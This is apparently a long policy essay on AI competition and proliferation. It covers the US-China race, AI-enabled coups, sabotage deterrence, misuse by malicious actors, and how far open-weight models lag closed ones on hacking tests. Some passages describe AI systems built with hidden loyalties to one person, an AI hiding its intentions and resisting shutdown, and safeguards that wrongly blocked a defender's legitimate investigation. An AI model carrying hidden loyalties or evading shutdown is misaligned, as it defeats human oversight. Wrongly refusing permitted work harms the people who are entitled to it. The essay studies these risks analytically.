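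This evidence supports Anthropic's view that the lead could grow, but it also shows how easily a developer can lose its lead. A rival that can copy a new model's abilities by questioning it doesn't need to repeat the research. Rendall and colleagues list Helen Toner among those who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A developer could keep its best model to itself to prevent distillation, but it would earn less from the model and still have to guard against spies.

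Anthropic has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors, and some dispute its picture of China. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the ChinAI newsletter, compares the company's policy papers to religious dogma and accuses the company of refusing to consider contradictory evidence. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking the race it fears.

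Anthropic claims less than Bostrom did. It says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, and it expects a continuing contest instead. It also thinks China could make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to use faster in its economy and security services. An authoritarian state could therefore gain a lot, and a democracy could lose ground, even if the democracy got there first.

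### If someone uses AI to seize power at home

A coup needs soldiers to carry it out and officials to go along with it, and in established democracies they usually won't. Forethought argues that AI could remove this obstacle in any country, including the one that wins the race. If AI systems replaced most soldiers, civil servants and engineers, a leader might no longer need anyone's consent.

Forethought describes three ways AI could help one person or a small group seize power. A head of state could insist that military AI systems obey him personally, and could plausibly justify this by his role as commander-in-chief. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden loyalty to him into their successors, and that loyalty might pass from one generation to the next until an army bought systems that had it. Or a few people could keep the best systems to themselves and use them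 to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack the army's robots. One of Forethought's scenarios combines most of these methods. The director of a government superintelligence project replaces his researchers with obedient AI systems and has them hide a loyalty to him in everything the project builds. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, the director surrounds the White House with robots.

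Forethought acknowledges that these scenarios require AI far more advanced than today's. Most of its routes to a military coup also require an army that already relies on autonomous systems. Armies adopt new equipment slowly, which gives legislatures time to set rules. But armies could hurry if they fear falling behind a foreign rival, so the race between countries can raise the risk of a coup within one. Forethought expects access to the best AI to become more concentrated as costs rise, governments merge projects, and AI systems replace the researchers who now need frontier models for their work.

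People who fear a Chinese victory want American developers to be far ahead, but a long lead worries people who fear a coup, because one of those developers, or the US government, could control systems that nobody else can match or even inspect. Forethought says the danger of a coup is much greater with a single frontier project than with several, and it advises governments not to centralise development unless they need to in order to reduce other risks. Anthropic would prefer a small number of leading companies, all American, which leaves some room for them to check one another.

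Forethought also proposes audits for hidden loyalties, rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup, and a requirement that armies buy AI from several suppliers. It wants developers to share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups. Open release would go further, but Bostrom warned in a 2017 paper on openness in AI that publishing source code, and possibly capabilities, could tighten the race around the time advanced AI arrives.

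Wide access doesn't remove the danger of a coup. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that once abilities like those of Mythos Preview have spread, a small group could disrupt important digital infrastructure at the right moment with less expertise than before. A faction that couldn't overpower the state might then need fewer people to paralyse it. It would still have to take and hold power, and a monopoly on advanced AI would help much more with that.

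### If a rival strikes first

A country that expects to lose the race may attack its rival before the rival wins. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They expect countries to face the same temptation with AI, and think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace.

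They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI, and because each state expects this, none makes such a bid.

The possible attacks form a ladder:

- spying on a developer's staff, communications and buildings;
- covert sabotage, such as tampering with a model during training so that it turns out badly;
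- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants;
- physical strikes on the same targets;
- attacks on many data centres at once, or threats against things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position, because large AI projects are easy to damage and hard to protect. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction or recruit an insider. Covert attacks are also hard to detect, because training runs often go wrong on their own.

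To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to make clear their willingness to sabotage, agree not to fortify their data centres, and build them far from cities. Inspections would help a rival tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers. They hope the stalemate would postpone superintelligence without a long treaty negotiation, but don't intend it to last for decades.

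MAIM requires states to deter something that is difficult to see. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, and experts often misjudge them. If automated research made progress ten times faster and a government took three months to notice, check its evidence and decide, the leader would meanwhile make two and a half years of progress at the old pace. A nervous government would therefore have to act early, on weak evidence. Covert sabotage delays a project but is a weaker deterrent, because a developer that blames a software bug has no reason to abandon its plans.

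Rendall and colleagues also doubt that either superpower would carry out the more violent threats. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. Taiwan is another possible source of conflict between the two countries because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

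According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a state could survive coming second, and a preventive attack would make little sense. But this would reassure governments only if they believed it, and Rendall and colleagues note that even an unfounded fear of a first strike can make states quick to attack.

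### Whether power comes from invention or adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor challenge a different part of the argument. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that a long chain of events separates a gain in AI capability from its effects on society, and that benefits and harms arrive when people deploy AI, which happens slowly. They restate this argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

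Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process from invention to adoption into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it, such as a code editor. Individuals start using those products, for example to make simple apps, and finally people and institutions reorganise around them. Each stage has its own speed limits, and better models don't remove most of them. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the problems caused by the delay are obvious.

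The two authors argue that this also applies to self-improving AI, because an AI that improves its own design would still face obstacles outside itself. The leader in the earlier example might have systems five years ahead of its rival's, but it would still have to build the submarine detectors, test them at sea and train crews, all within six months.

Some military evidence also supports this. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports political scientist Michael Horowitz's view that AI could favour both first movers and states that can integrate it at scale. It also describes a 2026 assessment from the research organisation RAND, which suggests that cheaper autonomous weapons may favour countries with the industry to mass-produce them, although sophisticated weapons would still have a role. In such a war, a country with the second-best model and ten times as many drones could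 easily beat the country with the best model.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. That claim looks weaker now. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that the early stages of self-improvement may already be visible, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. Anthropic says that AI increasingly helps build the next models, and expects this to turn an advantage in computing power into a lasting lead.

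However, AI can do much of the engineering without making progress ten times faster. Anthropic notes that finding better algorithms takes a lot of computing power, because developers have to run experiments. A million artificial researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. This favours the country with the most chips, but it also limits how much a lead of a few months can grow.

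Even a large speed-up would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, since they never claimed that capabilities would stop improving. Their critics doubt that earlier technologies are a good guide to AI. *AI is not normal technology* grants that they make good points about slow adoption in risky fields, but argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. If so, the slow effects seen so far would be weak evidence of what comes later.

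Much of this disagreement depends on which kind of power the winner wants. A country that wants a bigger economy or a new fleet needs factories, permits and trained people, and a six-month lead would usually run out before they were in place. Hacking needs far less. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They are writing about misuse, but the same is true of a government's own hackers, so Anthropic's "weeks, not years" is more believable for cyberattacks than for most weapons. An intelligence service that is first to a new hacking ability could do serious damage before its rivals catch up. A criminal group could also skip the slow adoption process once the ability reaches it, even if others had the ability first.

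## Why the spread of capabilities to malicious actors could matter more

How soon a criminal group gets a new AI capability depends partly on the cost of building a model that has it, and that cost falls quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The misuse-timing view starts from this trend. If costs keep falling, most of the dangerous capabilities that leading companies develop will eventually come within reach of people who want to do harm.

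### Why leaders come first and others follow

Pilz and colleagues attribute the falling cost to cheaper chips and better algorithms. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computation needed for 93% accuracy every nine months. Their model combines the two:

performance = f(g(investment))

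Here g converts dollars into computation, f converts computation into performance, and both improve over time. At the rates above, the cost of a given result halves about every six and a half months. A result that cost $1,000 would then cost about $6 four years later, which is close to what happened.

The improvement has an access effect, because more people can afford any given level of performance. It also has a performance effect, because everyone, including the richest developer, gets more performance for the same money. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both with an imaginary "Capability X", which a model gains once its performance passes a certain level. A large investor trying to advance the frontier reaches Capability X first. Further improvements bring it within the budget of a secondary actor, such as a small AI company, and eventually of an individual.

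Suppose the large investor spends $1 billion on a model, the secondary actor $50 million and the individual $50,000 (these budgets are invented). If costs fall as fast as they did for image recognition, the secondary actor can train a model with Capability X 28 months after the large investor, and the individual can do so after nearly eight years. But by the time the secondary actor has Capability X, the large investor's $1 billion buys as much as $20 billion did at the start. The large investor may by then have found a Capability Y that nobody else can afford.

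The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new algorithms, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. But AI companies' investment grew thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and the leaders now keep their best algorithms secret, so they are further ahead than the example suggests. The last assumption matters more for misuse, because someone who downloads or steals a finished model doesn't need a training budget. This is how the availability lag for building exploits could be under five months.

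Pilz and colleagues point out that capabilities can appear abruptly even as performance rises smoothly, and that a leading developer may discover a dangerous one only after releasing the model. Some dangerous capabilities may also be achievable without a large investor. AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3, a language model developed in the same year.

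### Why many users could be worse than a few developers

Almost anyone can use a capability that has spread, whereas only a few organisations can race at the frontier. Suppose 10,000 people could carry out an attack with an AI system's help, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them tries that year is 63%. If only 100 people could do it, the chance would be 1%.

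Large groups of strangers are also hard to bargain with or threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to restrain rival superpowers, but they think terrorists are too unpredictable to deter this way, so states must limit their capabilities. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that killed 13 people and injured over 5,000 with sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. AI could supply the expertise such a group lacks. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern.

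The danger from malicious actors would remain even if the race ended well, because older models would still be on thousands of private machines. A careful winner might use its superintelligence to repair vulnerable systems, but it would have to do so before someone attacked them.

### Whether to stop the spread

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states indefinitely. They base their plan on the controls that have helped make nuclear, chemical and biological catastrophes rare. It has three parts:

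- **Compute security.** Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence that records the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would check that the chips were still there, and the chips could shut themselves down if someone moved them to an unauthorised country.
- **Information security.** Developers would protect their model weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible to keep out a superpower's spies, and say that trying would drive away foreign researchers.
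- **Safeguards.** Models would refuse dangerous requests, filters would catch what got past the refusals, and scientists with a legitimate need would have to prove who they were.

They also want countries to agree not to publish the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist.

The plan depends on judging whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it mainly helps defenders, and restrict it if it mainly helps attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They would restrict AI for biological weapons and for attacks on critical infrastructure. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, and infrastructure operators often can't install a fix promptly because the system has to run without interruption, other equipment needs the old version, or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. Some flaws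 stay open for decades.

Rival governments may find it easier to agree on keeping AI capabilities from malicious actors than on slowing the race. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons, since neither country wanted terrorists to have them. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China share a similar interest in keeping track of AI chips.

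Toner accepts most of their premises. She agrees that AI could make massive attacks much easier, that someone will attempt one, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions of people. But she objects that long-term control becomes more invasive and less effective as training costs fall. In the example above, a government that wanted to watch everyone able to train a model with Capability X would start with billion-dollar projects. Within 28 months it would have to watch $50 million projects, and eventually individuals with $50,000.

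She supports some restrictions. She wants companies to continue keeping new frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear, and she thinks location-checking chips might help verify an agreement between the United States and China. She also suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation want less restriction than they seem to. When she presses them, they often turn out to fear an AI takeover at least as much as terrorism, and to want open releases delayed by only a year or two. Talking about terrorists sounds more respectable, she writes, but it makes them appear to want permanent surveillance. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, because they explicitly want lasting controls to prevent misuse.

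Kapoor and Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight Institute, put more weight on the political drawbacks of controls. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, constant inspection and sometimes military force, and it was enforceable only because enriched uranium is hard to do without. They argue that AI has no equivalent, so controls can delay wide access by a few months at most. To delay it longer, a government would have to license model releases, restrict access even to closed models, and perhaps limit where researchers could work.

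The United States once restricted the export of encryption software, proposed giving the government a way to read private messages, and investigated a programmer for releasing his code. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. This history shows how far controls can reach, but it is weaker evidence about whether releasing an AI model is safe. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, while a model that builds exploits can directly damage someone else's systems.

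Kapoor and Narayanan also call nonproliferation brittle. If a society relies on it and someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the protection could fail all at once, leaving the society with few other defenses.

Several sides support testing models before release. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary tests a fairly mild measure that could give defenders more time. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and said it had not asked for a general ban on open weights. Dario Amodei, the company's head, thinks a ban on Chinese open models would do little against the real threat because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). But an American testing law has limited force over a model that a foreign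 company publishes abroad. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can help only at certain chokepoints.

### How long people are exposed

The two sides disagree about methods, but both want to shorten the period in which attackers have a capability and defenders aren't ready for it. A simple formula gives its length:

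exposed time = time defences need − advance warning − availability lag

If the result is negative, the exposed time is zero. Advance warning is the time between a clear forecast of a capability and its first appearance at the frontier. Toner's adaptation buffer is the sum of this warning time and the availability lag. The formula assumes that defenders start working as soon as the forecast is clear.

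Suppose a capability like building exploits comes with one month of warning and a lag of four and a half months, giving a buffer of five and a half months. If the makers of a web browser need three months to find the most serious flaws, fix them and send the update to users, they finish with two and a half months to spare and users are never exposed. Delaying the capability's spread by another year would not make those users any safer from it.

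Suppose a water utility needs three years to replace its old control software. It would be exposed for 30.5 months (36 − 1 − 4.5). The utility and the government could shorten this period in several ways.

| Change | Exposed time of the utility |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5 months |
| Wide availability comes six months later | 24.5 months |
| Warning comes six months earlier | 24.5 months |
| The replacement takes half as long | 12.5 months |
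| All three | 0.5 months |

Delaying the spread of capabilities by a month, getting an extra month of warning, and finishing the work a month sooner all shorten the utility's exposure equally. The best choice depends on how much each costs and how much of it is achievable. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that controls delay the spread by only a few months, the utility's safety depends mostly on how quickly it can replace its software.

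Toner wants to lengthen the buffer at both ends, with modest delays and better forecasts. Companies can inform those forecasts with uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. She wrote in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so.

The formula also implies that nonproliferation is most useful when nobody knows how to defend against a capability. The time defences need then has no limit, so preparation can't close the gap, but each month of delay prevents attacks that would otherwise have been possible. Hendrycks and colleagues think engineered viruses may come close to this case, because attackers could create new ones faster than anyone could develop cures.

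Its assumptions favor defenders in some ways. If the utility doesn't start work until the capability is widely available, it loses the whole buffer and is exposed for all 36 months. The buffer can also disappear for reasons outside the utility's control. Toner worries that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. There would then be no lag and probably no warning.

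### Preparing for a capability that has spread

Preparing faster can also mean taking different measures, not just making the same repairs more quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, breaks the path from a model to a disaster into five steps. A developer builds a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Nonproliferation tries to limit the spread, while adaptation takes the spread as given and addresses the last three steps. The researchers compare this to climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and build flood defences.

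In one example, a terrorist group uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Governments could make such an attack less likely by agreeing to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders. Infrastructure operators could make it less likely to succeed by using AI to find and fix flaws and by warning one another about attacks. If the attack succeeded, backup power in hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the electricity grid would limit the damage.

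How long defences take therefore depends on what people are trying to prevent. The utility in the example may need three years to keep hackers out of its control software, but perhaps only four months to train its staff to run the pumps by hand. With a buffer of five and a half months, it could finish the training before the capability became widely available, so people would still have water even if hackers broke in.

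Toner suggests similar measures. Governments could teach infrastructure operators about the attacks they are likely to face, and pay for defensive software that uses the newest models. For biology, she mentions stockpiles of protective equipment, faster vaccine production and DNA synthesis screening (checking orders for custom DNA). She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field. Most of them don't require a frontier model. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Helen Toner*), she said that getting simple defensive tools to the people who run water plants may matter more than what the most advanced model can do.

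Bernardi and colleagues describe adapting as a cycle in which a society assesses the risks, chooses responses, carries them out and checks whether they worked. They call the capacity to do this resilience. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) builds on their work and tries to measure resilience. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies a similar idea to decisions about releasing models. Under this framework, a model that is acceptable in a well-prepared society can be too dangerous in an unprepared one.

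The obvious weakness of this strategy is that societies adapt slowly. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour resilience, admit that the US government is bad at building it. That work requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of local organisations to act. Restricting a few companies may take only an order from the president, so it is tempting even when it does less good.

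The two strategies can also compete for resources. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on keeping models from malicious actors may draw money and political attention away from upgrading vulnerable infrastructure. A government would gain little from delaying those actors' access by six months if it spent that time defending the controls instead of upgrading the infrastructure.

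### Whether better models keep defenders ahead

The performance effect supports the objection that defenders with the newest models can beat attackers with older ones. Pilz and colleagues think this could work for some threats but not all. For example, a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. The leaders' advantage also shrinks if a task has a performance ceiling, beyond which better models bring little practical gain. The leaders could still run far more copies of their models than a small group of attackers could, but a hostile state would have better models and more chips than such a group.

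In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) says he thinks AI may help defenders more than attackers. He points out that defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have more chips and control the software under attack, and that skilled attackers could already get into almost any organisation without AI. He wants the best closed models to be widely available, with monitoring for abuse, and American companies to release more open ones.

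A July 2026 open letter published by Microsoft (2026) and supported by more than 70 companies likewise says that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards wrongly classified its work as an attack and blocked it. It used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The case shows that restrictions can hurt defenders, though a closed model with an exception for verified defenders might have worked as well. Axios reports that Amodei rejected the letter's claim that open models necessarily give defenders an advantage.

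Kapoor and Narayanan offer a historical reason for optimism. For years, programmers have used automated tools to find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download these tools, and they have become a standard part of defence. But an attacker who found a flaw with one usually still had to work out how to exploit it, whereas GLM-5.3 can both find flaws and work out how to exploit them. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that earlier transitions were rough. In the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds took major websites offline.

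Good models don't ensure that repairs get installed, either. *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, a Hindustan Times opinion piece by a Vanderbilt University cybersecurity researcher, describes how AI models, including OpenAI's, helped find serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. The finders reported the flaws privately in August 2026, and the maintainers spent two months on a fix. Amazon still saw someone trying to exploit the flaws four days before they became public. Within days of their disclosure, attackers were using them to break into systems in four countries. Toner told The Cognitive Revolution that she expects a dangerous transition period even if AI eventually favours defenders, because a teenager can start using a new model much sooner than thousands of infrastructure operators can work through their old code.

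How much damage people suffer while exposed is a separate question. GLM-5.3 was an early test, because its weights became public before most defences were ready. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert at first saw little public evidence that much had changed, and concluded that even an accidental release of Claude Mythos Preview in April would have accelerated existing trouble without creating a new kind of disaster. At the end of October, after a wave of serious flaws and reported hacks, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by this view but was nervous about it. He was calm partly because an exploit is only one part of an attack. For instance, the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 works only if the victim visits a website the attacker has prepared.

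If he is right, months of exposure may do less harm than the misuse-timing view implies. But two or three months is only long enough to show that exposure doesn't cause immediate collapse, not how much damage attackers will do once they have learned to use the models well.

### When new capabilities come too quickly

Toner doesn't claim that adaptation will be enough. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic upheaval and international crises, she would be pessimistic about the world's chances of coping.

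Many defences depend on the same people. Suppose one national team handles every new threat, each takes it six months, and each comes with a buffer of six months before the capability spreads. If the threats arrive a year apart, the team finishes each time just as the capability spreads. If they arrive three months apart, it deals with the first in time, but people are exposed to the second for three months, the third for six and the fourth for nine. Each buffer is still six months long, but half of the second and all of the third and fourth pass while the team is working on earlier threats.

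Hiring more people would help, and so would defences that work against many threats. A hospital with reliable backups is better prepared for most cyberattacks, whichever model the attacker uses. But how quickly new capabilities arrive depends partly on how fast frontier developers move, so a race can weaken defences against misuse even if every developer keeps its own models secure.

### What the argument leaves out

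Toner limits her argument to misuse, but Bernardi and colleagues also apply their framework to one form of loss of control, in which companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better than people. Governments could require human approval for the most important decisions, protect whistleblowers and remove AI systems that make bad decisions. These measures depend on people noticing the problem while they can still correct it, and they might not if an AI system hid its intentions and resisted being shut down.

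The spread of capabilities also matters for the danger of losing control of AI. Pilz and colleagues consider a case in which a leading developer finds that a new model is uncontrollable and decides not to deploy it. As costs fell, more people could build a similar model, and one of them might be less careful. The leaders could agree to pause together, but a pause works best while only a few organisations have the capability. Unless researchers used that time to learn how to control such models, the pause would only delay an accident.

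## How long capabilities take to become widely available

A shorter availability lag gives defenders less time before criminals can download a model with a given capability. Researchers estimate the lag by giving open-weight and closed models the same tests, then counting the months from a closed model's release to the release of the first open-weight model that does as well. Most estimates from the past year fall between three and seven months, but the figure depends heavily on what the tests measure and how researchers count the months.

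### Tests of hacking skill

In July 2026, AISI published test results for two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It first gave them 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, finding software flaws and attacking websites. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, while the eight hardest required more than ten years' experience in the field. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt.

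GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, two of the best closed models from February. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap with closed models had been six to ten months.

AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't among the best hacking models even when it was released.

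AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months combines the two kinds of test, but AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks, and a model that stalls may lack a particular hacking skill or lose track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

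In a separate test, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the best models had improved since February. One of its tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a full exploit for each of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%.

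Later in July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. On ExploitBench, the leading American models gained full control of the target for 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did so for none.

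GLM-5.3 followed in August. In October, Epoch AI estimated that it was six to seven months behind the best closed models on a combined measure of hacking skill. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap had grown since AISI's July estimate.

### Tests of general ability

The gap looks smaller for general ability, which Epoch AI measures by combining many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. In October 2025, it found an average gap of about three months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For the first five months of 2026, it found a gap of four months.

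The later estimate depends on how Epoch AI handled statistical noise. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of its test results. It counted an open-weight model as matching an older closed model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If it had simply required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the gap would have been six months.

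Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a simpler method on a different index. For each open-weight model, he looked up the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, because no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi in the intervening 29 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Malicious actors can use whichever open-weight model is best, so the Chinese figure matters more for misuse.

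These numbers don't show clearly whether the lag is shrinking. In November 2024, Epoch AI put the lag at about a year, according to TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking*. Its example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. The same model was 71 days behind at release by Raschka's method, and level with the best closed model of its time in Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis. Some of the apparent fall from a year to three months therefore comes from changes in method.

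The lag is even harder to forecast. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. It finds that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed models, and that their task length doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR, which collects the data, estimates that AI models' task length on software work has been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. If closed models improved at that rate instead, catching up would take more than three and a half years.

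### Why the figures differ

GLM-5.2 shows how much the choice of test matters, because several groups measured it.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, general ability | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests of general ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
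| AISI's 32-step network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The first figure comes from the web page *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and the others follow from the two government assessments. In CAISI's tests, hacking skill was two months closer to the frontier than general ability, so it isn't always further behind. The gap does seem bigger on long tasks than on short ones, since a small weakness at any one of 32 steps can end the attack.

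The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests. CAISI's results fit this explanation. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had kept private.

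A model's capabilities also depend on the tools and token budget it gets. The safety research firm Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks and found that open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the rate Lyptus measured, models would take about ten months to improve that much. If open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker could more than make up for the lag by using five times as many, though a defender could use more too.

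Safeguards can also make the lag look shorter than it is, because a closed model that refuses a request scores nothing for it, even if it could have done the work. In August, Axios reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, which taken alone would mean there was no lag. CAISI measured the closed models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, so its figures are a better guide to what those models can do.

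A lag in months is a poor measure of how much weaker the open-weight models are. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026). At that rate, a model four months behind handles tasks a little over half as long, and a model seven months behind handles tasks about a third as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin. When the best models improve this suddenly, the same lag in months gives defenders with access to them a larger advantage.

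### Hidden models and shortcuts

All these estimates measure the lag from when a closed model becomes public, or at least when outsiders can test it, but the capability exists earlier. If a developer uses a model internally for two months before announcing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the announcement, the true lag is six months. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models.

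Some models are never released to the public, which hides more of the gap. In CAISI's assessment, the publicly available GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 41% and 38% on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners, scored 57%. Comparing GLM-5.2 only with the public models would miss almost half of its distance from the frontier. Epoch AI says its four-month estimate may be too low for the same reason.

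The months before a model becomes public help defenders, such as power companies, only if the developer tells them what is coming or lets them use the model. But even a secret lead matters to someone worried about the race, because the developer can use the model to build the next one.

Some attackers don't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. A spy who steals a closed model's weights has no lag. A criminal who buys access from a reseller can use a closed model from the day it goes on sale, though the developer's filters still apply and the developer may notice the abuse and close the account. Distillation can shorten the wait for everyone by helping open-weight developers catch up sooner.

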